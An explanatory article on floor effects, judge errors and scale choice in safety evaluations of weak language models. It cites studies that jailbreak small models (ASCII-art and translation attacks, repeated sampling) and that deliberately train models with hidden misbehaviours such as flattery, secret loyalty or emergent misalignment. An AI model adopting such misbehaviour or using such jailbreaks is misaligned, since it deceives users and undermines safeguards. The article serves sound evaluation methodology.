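# Floor effects and measurement sensitivity in safety evaluations of weak models

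## Background: testing safety interventions on weak models

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does something harmful, such as explaining how to run a phishing scam or choosing the deceptive option in a scenario that offers one. Researchers use these evaluations to judge interventions, which are changes meant to alter a model's safety, such as new training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), a system prompt or a filter. Suppose a small model gives 4 harmful answers to 200 prompts. Its harm rate, the share of responses that count as harmful, is 2%. This is the baseline rate, measured before any intervention. The researchers then apply an intervention and run the same 200 prompts again, and they may count 2 harmful answers, or none, or 9. They then have to work out what that count shows about the intervention.

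The question is hard to answer because 4 in 200 is already near the bottom of the scale. A harm rate cannot fall below zero, so even a very good intervention can remove at most four harmful answers. Statisticians call this difficulty in detecting differences near the lowest possible value a floor effect, and the same difficulty near the highest value a ceiling effect. Psychologists see floor effects in intelligence testing. If preschool children take a test meant for adults, many of them score near the minimum, and their scores no longer show how their abilities differ. Much safety research runs a similar risk because it starts on models that are small, old or only partly trained.

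### How responses become a rate

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, builds each evaluation from a dataset of prompts, a "solver" that produces an answer to each prompt, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. In psychometrics, the science of testing people, a single question is called an item, and the term applies equally well to a prompt or a scenario. The scorer in a safety evaluation is usually called the judge, and may be a person, a simple program or another language model.

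The harm rate only measures harm if the items are harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier benchmark and found requests for tips on using dating apps. They also judged whether answering the ten prompts about political activities would violate OpenAI's usage policy: one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers such items gets a higher harm rate without being more dangerous.

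Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the second. Evaluators therefore often sample several responses per item. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) sampled 8 responses to each of 168 prompts from three models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, for a total of 1,344 responses per model. A judge model rated every response for alignment and coherence, and a response counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. The models' misalignment rates ranged from 26.8% to 34.5%. Under this rule, incoherent responses stay in the total but never count as misaligned, which can substantially lower the measured rate for a model that often produces nonsense.

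Repeated samples of the same item give less information than the same number of separate items. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, separates variation between questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Two tasks in its data had nearly the same average score, about 83%, but on one of them the models were more consistent on each question and varied more from question to question. If the 200 answers in the opening example had come from 50 prompts with four samples each, all 4 harmful answers might belong to a single prompt.

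There is also a choice about how to add the responses up. The plain method is to divide the number of harmful responses by the number of responses. Studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, often count prompts instead: a prompt is a success for the attacker if at least one of K responses to it is harmful. The share of such prompts is one common version of the "attack success rate", the jailbreak literature's usual name for a harm rate. If each response is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful response is

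1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if p is 1%, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts. In their main benchmark, Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, had a harm rate of 0 out of 50 on plain harmful requests. When they sent the same requests 100 times each, the same judge model found at least one harmful response to half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% may be too high, but the 0 out of 50 clearly did not mean that the model always refused.

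The choice of judge can matter even more than the counting rule. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and translated the answers back. A keyword judge, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). The count fell to 4 (2.7%) with a judge model that also considered how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the final responses of one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 of 50 just translated the request back into English.

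Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what judge errors do to a rate. If α is the true harm rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Near the floor, the second term dominates. For a perfectly safe model α is 0, and a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses will on average report 4 harmful answers in 200. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends checking an automatic judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and these false positives are one reason to do so. Software defaults are also worth checking, because in at least one of the model graders in *Inspect*, the model under evaluation grades its own answers unless the user names another model,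 and a weak model is unlikely to be a good judge.

A rate is informative mainly when compared with another rate measured the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a clinical trial, where nobody would compare three-year survival in one group with two-year survival in the other. The models with and without the intervention need to be tested on the same items, with the same settings, judge and number of samples. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a version of their model on harmless medical advice, and that version gave no misaligned answers out of 112. But those answers came from a different set of prompts, so Haseeb and Tahir do not treat the 0% as a matched baseline for their misaligned models.

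### What makes a model weak, and why researchers use one

A weak model is one with little capability relative to the test at hand. Parameter count is only a rough guide to this. The definition includes the test because a model can be weak for one test and much less so for another. In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 64% of direct harmful requests, so it was capable of answering them. Its harm rate fell to 9% under a jailbreak that spells out the dangerous word in pictures made of keyboard characters. It was weak for this test because it could not read the pictures. It tended to reply with meaningless phrases that the judge classed as harmless, so the lower rate did not reflect any gain in safety.

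Early training checkpoints and old systems can be weak in the same sense. NAAIMES advises evaluators to consider whether a benchmark's difficulty suits its purpose, because one that is too easy or too hard is useless for comparing models. The advice is about capability tests, but it also applies to any safety test that a model must understand before it can fail.

Researchers have good reasons to use weak models despite these problems, one being that they take less computing to train. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI in the training data affect how a model behaves. This required training whole models several times with different data, and even at 6.9 billion parameters each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Training this way let the researchers control all of the training data. On questions with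 one aligned and one misaligned answer, the baseline model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, about 1% of the training data, raised the figure to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The researchers averaged results over eight prompt formats, with the answers in both orders, because the layout of a question can affect how such models answer. They also added a billion tokens (word fragments) of multiple-choice questions to the training data so that the models would know the format. Otherwise, the scores might have reflected unfamiliarity with multiple choice as much as any tendency to misbehave.

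Weak models are also attractive when their weights are open, because anyone can download them, retrain them and alter their internal workings. Outside researchers can't do this with a model that is only available through a company's interface. Haseeb and Tahir retrained a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, then replaced the output of five attention heads, small components that pass information between words, with the output of the same heads in the original model. In the version trained on risky financial advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%.

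That experiment needed a misaligned model, and the obvious way to get one is to train a cheap open model to misbehave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden bad habits, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, so that others could test methods for finding them. They confirmed that each version showed its habit more strongly than the original model did. A 70-billion-parameter model is not small, but they also released versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Deliberate training of this kind produces a model whose misbehavior is known, and it raises the harm rate above zero so that an intervention has something to reduce.

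### Which end of the scale

Some studies report the share of harmful responses and others the share of safe ones. The two add up to 100%, so a harm rate at its floor is a safe rate at its ceiling. For example, *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a safe rate of 99.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain harmful requests, which is a harm rate of 0.2%. The safe rate fell to 86.5% under jailbreaks. Testing only plain requests would have made the model look almost perfectly safe.

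Weak models can have harm rates at either end of the scale. A harm rate near zero may mean that the model declines harmful requests or that it cannot carry them out. *JailMeter* (2026), a comparison of 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models, reports that smaller models can have lower harm rates than larger ones because they often lose track of complicated, multi-step jailbreak instructions.

At the opposite end is a model that understands the request but has never learned to refuse it. The best published evidence comes from two studies of small models from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer models. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) put 70 harmful questions to 63 models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Without any jailbreak, 38.1% of the models gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions. The worst,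 MobileLLaMA-1.4B, gave harmful answers to 77%, which leaves a safe rate of 23%, still above the floor of zero. Some of the apparently safe answers may have been failed attempts to comply, since the researchers found that this model and a few others went along with almost every harmful request. In three of the 14 risk categories (economic harm, government decisions and political lobbying), harm rates were close to 100% for nearly all models, so the safe rate was near its floor.

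Size alone does not determine a small model's harm rate. Yi and colleagues tested 13 small models and found a harm rate of 64% for TinyLlama but only 2% for Llama 3.2-1B, which is about the same size. Training seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the 2-billion-parameter model MiniCPM that differed in their final training, and found harm rates of 19% and 46% on direct requests.

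The two studies also report different results for some of the same models. Llama 3.2-1B has a harm rate on direct requests of 2% in one and 21% in the other, so whether it sits at the floor depends on the test. The studies used different questions, judges and system prompts, and the questions probably explain much of the difference. The 21% is 15 answers out of 70, and the three categories in which almost every model failed contain exactly 15 questions in total.

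### Odds and logits

Percentages are awkward to work with near 0 and 100, so statisticians often convert them into odds. If a model gives harmful responses at a rate p, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of harmful responses for every harmless one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds and, unlike a percentage, has no lower or upper limit.

| Harm rate | Harmful answers in 200 | Odds | Logit |
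|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.0101 (1 to 99) | −4.60 |
| 2% | 4 | 0.0204 (1 to 49) | −3.89 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.111 (1 to 9) | −2.20 |
| 50% | 100 | 1 (1 to 1) | 0 |

At low rates the odds nearly equal the rate, but the gap widens as the rate grows. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. An increase of one percentage point is 0.70 logits from 1% to 2%, but only 0.04 logits from 49% to 50%. Reporting safe responses instead of harmful ones changes only the sign of the logit, so a harm rate of 2% has a logit of −3.89 and the matching safe rate of 98% has a logit of +3.89. A test with no harmful answers has observed odds of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is not finite, so a model that scores zero cannot be placed on the logit scale without a further assumption about its true rate.

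## What a floor is and where floors come from

A test turns a quantity, such as a child's vocabulary or a model's tendency to give harmful answers, into a score. A floor effect occurs when scores are so close to the lowest the test can give that real differences in the quantity no longer produce detectable differences in the score.

A floor effect depends on both the test and who takes it. Suppose one four-year-old knows 500 words and another knows 2,000, and both score zero on an adult vocabulary test that starts with words like "ubiquitous". The first child could learn another thousand words and still score zero. A vocabulary test written for young children would easily separate the two.

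### What a floor effect is not

A low rate is not a floor effect if the test measures it precisely enough to detect a change. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 100 of 10,000 separate prompts, and to 50 after an intervention. Both rates are close to zero, but the difference between them is about four times its standard error (the typical size of its random error), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 prompts, the same rates would produce about two harmful answers and one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

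A floor effect also differs from a true null effect, where the intervention does nothing. Near the floor, the score barely changes whether or not the intervention works, so evidence for a null effect has to come from a test that would have shown a change if there had been one.

Restriction of range comes from the choice of subjects, not from the test. If a university admits only applicants with very high exam marks, those marks will barely predict which of its students do well, because the students' marks hardly differ, even though the exam still separates applicants in general. Similarly, researchers who compare only models that passed the same safety screening will tend to find small differences even with a sensitive test. They can fix this by including other models, but that does not help with a model whose own score is at the floor.

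A ceiling effect is the same problem at the opposite end of the scale.

### The end of the scale

The simplest floor is zero, since a rate cannot fall below it. Scoring cut-offs can leave more models at zero. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) counted an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100, a rule much like Haseeb and Tahir's. With such a rule, an intervention could lower a model's typical alignment score from 95 to 35 without changing its misalignment rate. The judge also gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score.

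The untreated model in this study, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a different measure. For each prompt there was one misaligned and one aligned answer, written in advance and similar in length, and the measure compared how probable the model found them:

margin = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer),

averaged over the prompts. The margin has no lower limit and can move even if the model never writes a misaligned answer itself.

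Nadaf used it to compare training on insecure code with training on the same code presented as teaching material. In earlier research, the insecure version made models misbehave on unrelated questions, and the teaching version mostly did not. The first training step on insecure code pushed the margin further towards misaligned answers in 69% of prompt groups, although the difference was small. After training, the judged rates were, if anything, higher for the teaching version, at 4.5% to 8.0% compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code. A continuous measure can pick up differences that a rate near zero misses, but a change in the probability of a prewritten answer is not the same as a change in behaviour.

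In a five-day experiment on prompt wording in 2026, researchers gave 14 models tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reworded the prompts in 26 ways, for example by adding typos or changing the tone. To make repeated runs feasible, they used only two or three original prompts per test. Many of the models' scores on the original prompts clustered near 0 or 1, which complicated the experiment. The small number of prompts probably contributed to this. If a test has two prompts, the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and a model responds to each prompt the same way every time, its score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

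The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its sensitivity to wording. They warned about floor and ceiling effects but did not correct for them. A model that already scores 0 for misalignment cannot score lower when the wording changes, so the result is weak evidence that capability makes no difference to sensitivity. The only consistent pattern was that presenting a prompt as hypothetical increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, though a few Llama models seem to account for most of that trend.

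### Guessing

On multiple-choice tests the floor is usually above zero. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, its expected score is

s + (1 − s)/k.

A model that cannot read the questions has an s of 0, so it scores 25% on average with four options and 50% with two. Just above this floor, scores understate changes in knowledge. On a four-option test, a fall from 35% to 30% means the share of questions the model can answer without guessing has halved, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test answers, includes a guessing parameter for this reason.

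When each question has one aligned and one misaligned option, a model that guesses will have a misalignment rate of about 50%. Tice and colleagues reported rates of 45% and 51%, which could both come from a model that mostly guesses. They also reported a rate of 9% for a version trained on documents about well-behaved AI. That is too low to come from mostly guessing, so at least that version was responding to the content of the questions.

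The guessing floor is a particular problem for tests of "unlearning", which means trying to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to several models and tested them on WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning most of the models on just 50 documents from the material the methods were supposed to remove. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Adaptive-RMU alters the model's internal activations on the hazardous text, and gradient ascent trains the model to predict that text badly.

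| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after fine-tuning on 50 documents | General knowledge before that fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8% | not applicable | 65.7% |
| After Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| After gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Adaptive-RMU and gradient ascent both lowered the biology score to about the level of guessing. After Adaptive-RMU, training on fifty documents restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Fifty documents could hardly have taught the model that much biology from nothing, so most of the knowledge had probably survived. After gradient ascent, the score stayed low, but the model had also lost almost all of its general knowledge. Two other destructive methods gave exactly the same biology score, 24.7%, as would be expected if the damaged models always chose the same letter.

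A low score can also reflect real ignorance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents related to hazardous biology from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models largely resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that 25% was the wrong floor for the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%, about the same as the researchers' unfiltered model with the questions (53%). All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly this way. When the researchers left those out, the gap between the unfiltered model and the most heavily filtered one shrank from about 13 percentage points to 8.5.

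The guessing floor depends on the model as well as the questions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, collected 11,990 four-option questions from Ukrainian judicial exams and removed those that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could often answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining questions correctly from the options alone. Most of the models tested gained little from the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing, but it chose option A 92% of the time and A was correct slightly more often than the other letters. For weak models, such habits may matter more than the ability to infer answers from the options.

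### Judge errors

A judge that sometimes flags harmless answers creates another floor above zero. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate), and an intervention cuts the true harm rate in half, from 0.5% to 0.25%. By the judge-error formula from the background section, the observed rates are

- before: 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5% = 2.44%
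- after: 0.90 × 0.25% + 0.02 × 99.75% = 2.22%

The harm rate has halved, but the observed rate has fallen by only 9%, because most of the flagged answers are harmless and the intervention hardly affects them. In 10,000 answers before the intervention, the judge would flag about 244, of which 199 would be harmless. The guessing formula is a special case of the judge-error formula, with a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 1/k.

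Researchers who know the sensitivity and the false-positive rate can turn the judge-error formula around:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It recovers the 0.5% in the example, but near the floor it is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the researchers believe the rate is 2.2% when it is really 2%, their estimate drops from 0.5% to 0.27%.

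Measuring a false-positive rate precisely takes many human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. When tested on 94 pairs that were not similar, the judge wrongly labeled three (3.2%) as similar. The study therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so the height of this floor was quite uncertain.

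Using the same judge error rates to correct two models' scores is risky if the judge treats their answers differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared judges' verdicts with the known answers to exam questions. In biology, the same judge's sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In one comparison, using shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Something similar could happen in a safety test if an intervention changes a model's style. If the false-positive rate in the example rose from 2% to 3% after the intervention, the observed rate would rise from 2.44% to 3.22% even though the true rate had halved.

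A judge that misses most harmful answers can report a harm rate of zero even when a model gives many of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that a judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concluded that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate without separate human labels. If a judge catches 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, a model with a true harm rate of 2% has a 45% chance of scoring zero on 200 separate prompts.

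### Incoherent answers

Weak models, and models that an intervention has damaged, sometimes produce nonsense, which judges can mistake for harmful output. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tried to stop models from refusing harmful requests by switching off internal features associated with refusal. At the highest intervention strength on Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, only 31% of the outputs were coherent. In one check, a person read 30 outputs that the judge had called unsafe but an automatic check had called incoherent, and found all 30 meaningless.

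The automatic check of features such as length and repeated phrases was not enough for the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. One judge put that model's rate of coherent, harmful answers at 47.7%. A second judge, which checks whether an answer does what the request asked, put it at 0.8%. The intervention had also badly damaged the model's ability to solve maths problems. The two judges were much closer on the larger Gemma model, so a single judge may be least reliable on the weakest models.

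Researchers can count incoherent answers as harmless or leave them out, but either choice affects the result. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 4 are harmful, 96 are harmless and 100 are incoherent. An intervention makes the model fully coherent, and it now gives 6 harmful answers and 194 harmless ones.

| Treatment of incoherent answers | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|
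| Count them as harmful | 52% | 3% |
| Count them as harmless | 2% | 3% |
| Leave them out | 4% | 3% |

The same answers can show a huge improvement, a slight worsening or a slight improvement, depending on how incoherent answers are counted. Leaving them out shrinks the denominator from 200 to 100 before the intervention but keeps it at 200 afterwards. The 100 answers that remain may also come from easier prompts, in which case the two rates cover different sets of prompts.

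Reporting coherence alongside the harm rate reveals such problems. In one of Nadaf's experiments, blocking certain internal directions during training on bad advice reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the drop in misalignment cannot have come from misaligned answers turning into nonsense.

### Checking which floor is present

The value at which scores settle is a first clue to the cause of a floor. Scores near 25% on a four-option test suggest guessing, and a harm rate of about 2% in every model, including ones that should be very safe, suggests false positives. A score of exactly zero is harder to interpret because the scale may go no lower, the judge may be insensitive, or the model may be unable to do what the prompt asks.

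To check whether a test has a floor effect, researchers can run it on a model they know behaves worse, such as one deliberately trained to misbehave. If the worse model also scores close to zero, the test cannot detect differences in that range. They should also look at the judge's raw scores, because these may have changed without crossing the cut-off.

The most direct check for guessing is to hide the question and show only the options. Ovcharov also moved the correct answer through all four positions. A model that ignores the content of the options averages 25% this way, however strongly it prefers one letter, so any score above that must come from their content. After an attempt to remove knowledge from a model, a short round of fine-tuning on related text can show whether the knowledge comes back. The test also needs control questions on subjects that the model should still know. Ataee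 and Triantafillou require the original model to score well above chance on these, because otherwise the control score has no room to fall. Before unlearning, their Llama model scored 77.5% on the biology controls, but Zephyr-7B scored only 52.5%, which leaves less room for damage to show.

False positives are often quick to check when harm is rare, because a person can read every answer the judge flagged, which in the opening example means four answers. Missed harm takes more work to find, because someone has to read a sample of the answers the judge passed. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model before correcting a comparison. The hand-checked answers should come from the test's own prompts, because a judge that handles everyday conversation well may misjudge a clumsy refusal to explain a phishing scam.

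When some responses are incoherent, the safest approach is to publish how many were harmful, harmless and incoherent before and after the intervention, so that readers can calculate the harmful-response rate under any rule for counting the incoherent ones. A second judge of a different kind and a short test of general ability help show whether damaged text is affecting the first judge's results.

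## When harm looks larger than help because of the baseline

Suppose researchers take the small model that gave 4 harmful answers to 200 prompts and train one copy on documents that should make it worse and another on documents that should make it better. The first copy then gives 10 or 11 harmful answers, and the second gives 1 or 2. The two kinds of training may have been equally strong, even though the harm rate rose by about 3.3 percentage points in the first copy and fell by only about 1.3 in the second. Counts this small also vary a lot by chance, but even if the researchers knew every rate exactly, the larger rise would not show that harmful training is more powerful.

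### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises:

1. A model has some underlying propensity to give harmful answers, and an intervention shifts it up or down. Nobody observes the propensity directly.
2. The test reports a rate, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%.
3. The rate rises with the propensity, but along a curve that flattens towards both ends. It has to flatten, because if every equal step down in propensity removed the same number of percentage points, enough steps would take the rate below zero.

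The same shift in propensity therefore changes the rate by different amounts depending on the model's baseline rate. Unequal changes in percentage points do not by themselves show unequal effects on propensity.

Working out an example requires a specific curve. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which converts a logit back into a rate. If θ is the propensity in logits, the harm rate is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

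The table shows what happens when an intervention raises or lowers the propensity by one logit.

| Baseline rate | One logit up | One logit down | Rise in points | Fall in points | Rise ÷ fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 0.75% | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 3.9% | 13.2 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 76.8% | 6.1 | 13.2 | 0.5 |

For a shift of d logits in each direction, the ratio in the last column is

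((1 − p)e^d + p) / ((1 − p) + p·e^d).

As the baseline p approaches zero, this ratio approaches e^d, which is about 2.7 for a shift of one logit and 7.4 for a shift of two. Stronger interventions therefore produce a larger apparent asymmetry near the floor.

Above 50%, the asymmetry reverses, and help looks larger than harm. A one-logit shift in either direction would move MobileLLaMA-1.4B, the small model that gave harmful answers to 77% of questions, up to 90% or down to 55%. Someone who tested interventions only on models like this might conclude that safety training is easy and that little can make a model worse.

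These calculations treat every prompt as equally likely to produce a harmful answer, which is rarely true. Suppose 4 of the 200 prompts produce harmful answers about 95% of the time and the other 196 do so about once in 3,000 attempts. The expected number of harmful answers is 3.9. Raising the propensity by one logit on every prompt increases that number to only 4.1, while lowering it by one logit reduces the number to 3.5. The baseline is still about 2%, but the fall is larger than the rise because the four high-risk prompts are already near 100%. Whether harm looks larger than help therefore depends on how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, and a low average rate does not guarantee it.

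### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists ran into the same problem in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall gets worse with time in both conditions but drops further in one, and most researchers would say that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus then drew four steadily rising curves that could relate the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer, all of which fit the same recall figures. Two of the curves imply that people do forget faster in that condition, another implies that they forget equally fast in both, and the last implies that they forget more slowly where recall dropped further.

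Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. An interaction is removable if some rescaling that keeps all the scores in the same order would make the effects equal. A claim that harmful training has a larger effect than helpful training can also depend on how the scores are scaled, because it too compares the sizes of two differences.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal increases in speed, but on a 100 km trip the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. The two changes are therefore equal only if the driver cares about speed rather than time.

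Other interactions remain under every order-preserving rescaling. Suppose an intervention raises one model's harm rate from 2% to 5% and lowers another's from 40% to 30%. Rescaling can alter the size of these changes but not their direction, so the intervention makes one model worse and the other better on any such scale. This is called a crossover interaction because the lines cross in at least one of the two ways of plotting the four rates.

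A crossover can also occur when an intervention helps both models. Suppose one goes from 40% to 5% and the other from 30% to 20%. The first model starts out worse and ends up better. It also moves further on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, because the range from 5% to 40% contains the range from 20% to 30%. But when two copies of a model start from the same baseline and move in opposite directions, neither range contains the other, so which change is larger always depends on the scale.

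Larger experiments sometimes reveal an interaction that no rescaling can remove even though no lines cross. Loftus describes a test for this called double cancellation. Take three models with propensities p, q and r and three interventions with effects a, b and c, and suppose that on some scale a treated model's score is just the sum of the two. If r + b is greater than q + c, and q + a is greater than p + b, then adding the inequalities and cancelling q and b gives

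r + a > p + c.

In Loftus's example, the scores for the first two comparisons are 70% against 65% and 45% against 35%. The score for r with a is 50%, so the score for p with c must be lower. The data pass this check if that score is 40%, but if it is 55%, no order-preserving scale makes the effects additive, so the interaction is real.

Crossovers make the average effect hard to interpret. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) states in its subtitle that the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis "is always uninterpretable". The three effects in such an analysis are the average effect of each factor and their interaction. Suppose an intervention raises one model's harm rate from 2% to 6% and lowers another's from 60% to 55%. The average rate falls by half a percentage point, so the intervention looks slightly helpful. In logits, the changes are +1.14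 and −0.20, so on average it looks harmful.

Researchers often miss these distinctions. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 significant two-by-two interactions. Only four of the interactions were clear crossovers, and none of the articles cited Loftus. They also gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, a made-up result with a removable interaction and asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about the underlying mental process. Only four people pointed out the problem. None of the 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned it.

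In 42 of the 66 interactions, one factor appeared to have no effect at one level of the other. In principle, no rescaling can remove such an interaction, because a difference of exactly zero stays zero on any scale. But Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that the effect may seem absent only because a condition was too easy or too hard. A safety study could easily mistake a floor effect for a lack of effect. If an intervention lowers a large model's harm rate from 20% to 10% and leaves a small model's at 0%, it may seem to work only on large models, even though the small model had no room to improve.

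Adding up item scores on a test can create false interactions too. Embretson (1996), in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, addressed experiments that look for interactions in total test scores, and noted that a nonlinear rescaling can reduce or eliminate them. For example, a test might have 40 equally hard questions, and two groups of students might have abilities of −3 and −1 logits relative to those questions. A course then raises everyone's ability by one logit.

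| Test | Weaker group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 1.9 to 4.8 correct | 10.8 to 20.0 correct |
| Test four logits easier | 29.2 to 35.2 correct | 38.1 to 39.3 correct |

The course did the same for everyone, but the apparent gains depend on the test's difficulty. The stronger students seem to gain about three times as much as the weaker ones on the hard test, while the weaker students seem to gain about five times as much on the easy test.

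Scores with more than two levels have the same problem. Morse, Johanson and Griffeth (2012), in *Using the Graded Response Model to Control Spurious Interactions*, studied answers with several ordered categories, like a judge's rating from 1 to 5. Under some conditions, simple total scores produced false interactions too often, and rescaling the scores with an item response model made them less frequent.

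### Is the logit the right scale?

The logit is also only one of several plausible scales. Wagenmakers and colleagues themselves note that two effects being equal in logits does not make the other scales less valid. The probit scale assumes that a response is harmful when a normally distributed quantity passes a threshold. On this scale, going from 2% to 5.3% is a shift of +0.43, and going from 2% to 0.75% is a shift of −0.38. A fall equal in size to the rise would end at 0.64%, so the two scales give similar answers here.

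The objection limits what the logit can show, but it does not justify comparing the effects in percentage points. Concluding from +3.3 and −1.3 points that the harmful training had a stronger effect on propensity assumes that the rate is a linear function of propensity. That is also a choice of scale, and an especially poor one near the floor. The case against reading too much into percentage points holds for any curve that flattens there, even if the logit is wrong, but claiming that the two effects were equal requires the logit to be correct.

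Percentage points are the right measure for estimating how many harmful answers people will receive. In a million answers, a rise from 2% to 5.3% adds about 33,000 harmful ones, while a fall to 0.75% removes only about 13,000. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to interpreting an interaction this way, as a statement about the observed scores, but it is a mistake to treat it as a statement about the underlying process.

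Sometimes the shape of the curve is enough to settle the comparison. Loftus shows that more interactions become interpretable if the curve bends in only one direction. The logistic and probit curves both get steeper from 0% to 50%. On any curve that steepens this way, an upward shift in propensity changes the rate more than an equal downward shift. So if both rates stay at or below 50% and the fall is at least as large as the rise, the helpful shift must have been at least as large as the harmful one. A larger rise is ambiguous, because equal shifts could also produce it.

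Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest checking whether a pattern holds under several plausible transformations, and matching the groups' starting scores. A safety researcher comparing two models could choose prompts for each so that both start at about the same harm rate. A baseline near 50% is best for comparing harm with help in one model, because equal and opposite shifts then change the rate by equal amounts on any curve that is symmetrical around the middle.

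### Alignment and misalignment documents

The experiment by Tice and colleagues on documents about AI in training data is a useful test of the argument because its baseline is close to 50%. The misalignment rate of their 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 45% to 51% with the misalignment documents and fell from 45% to 9% with the alignment documents. In logits, the changes are +0.24 and −2.11.

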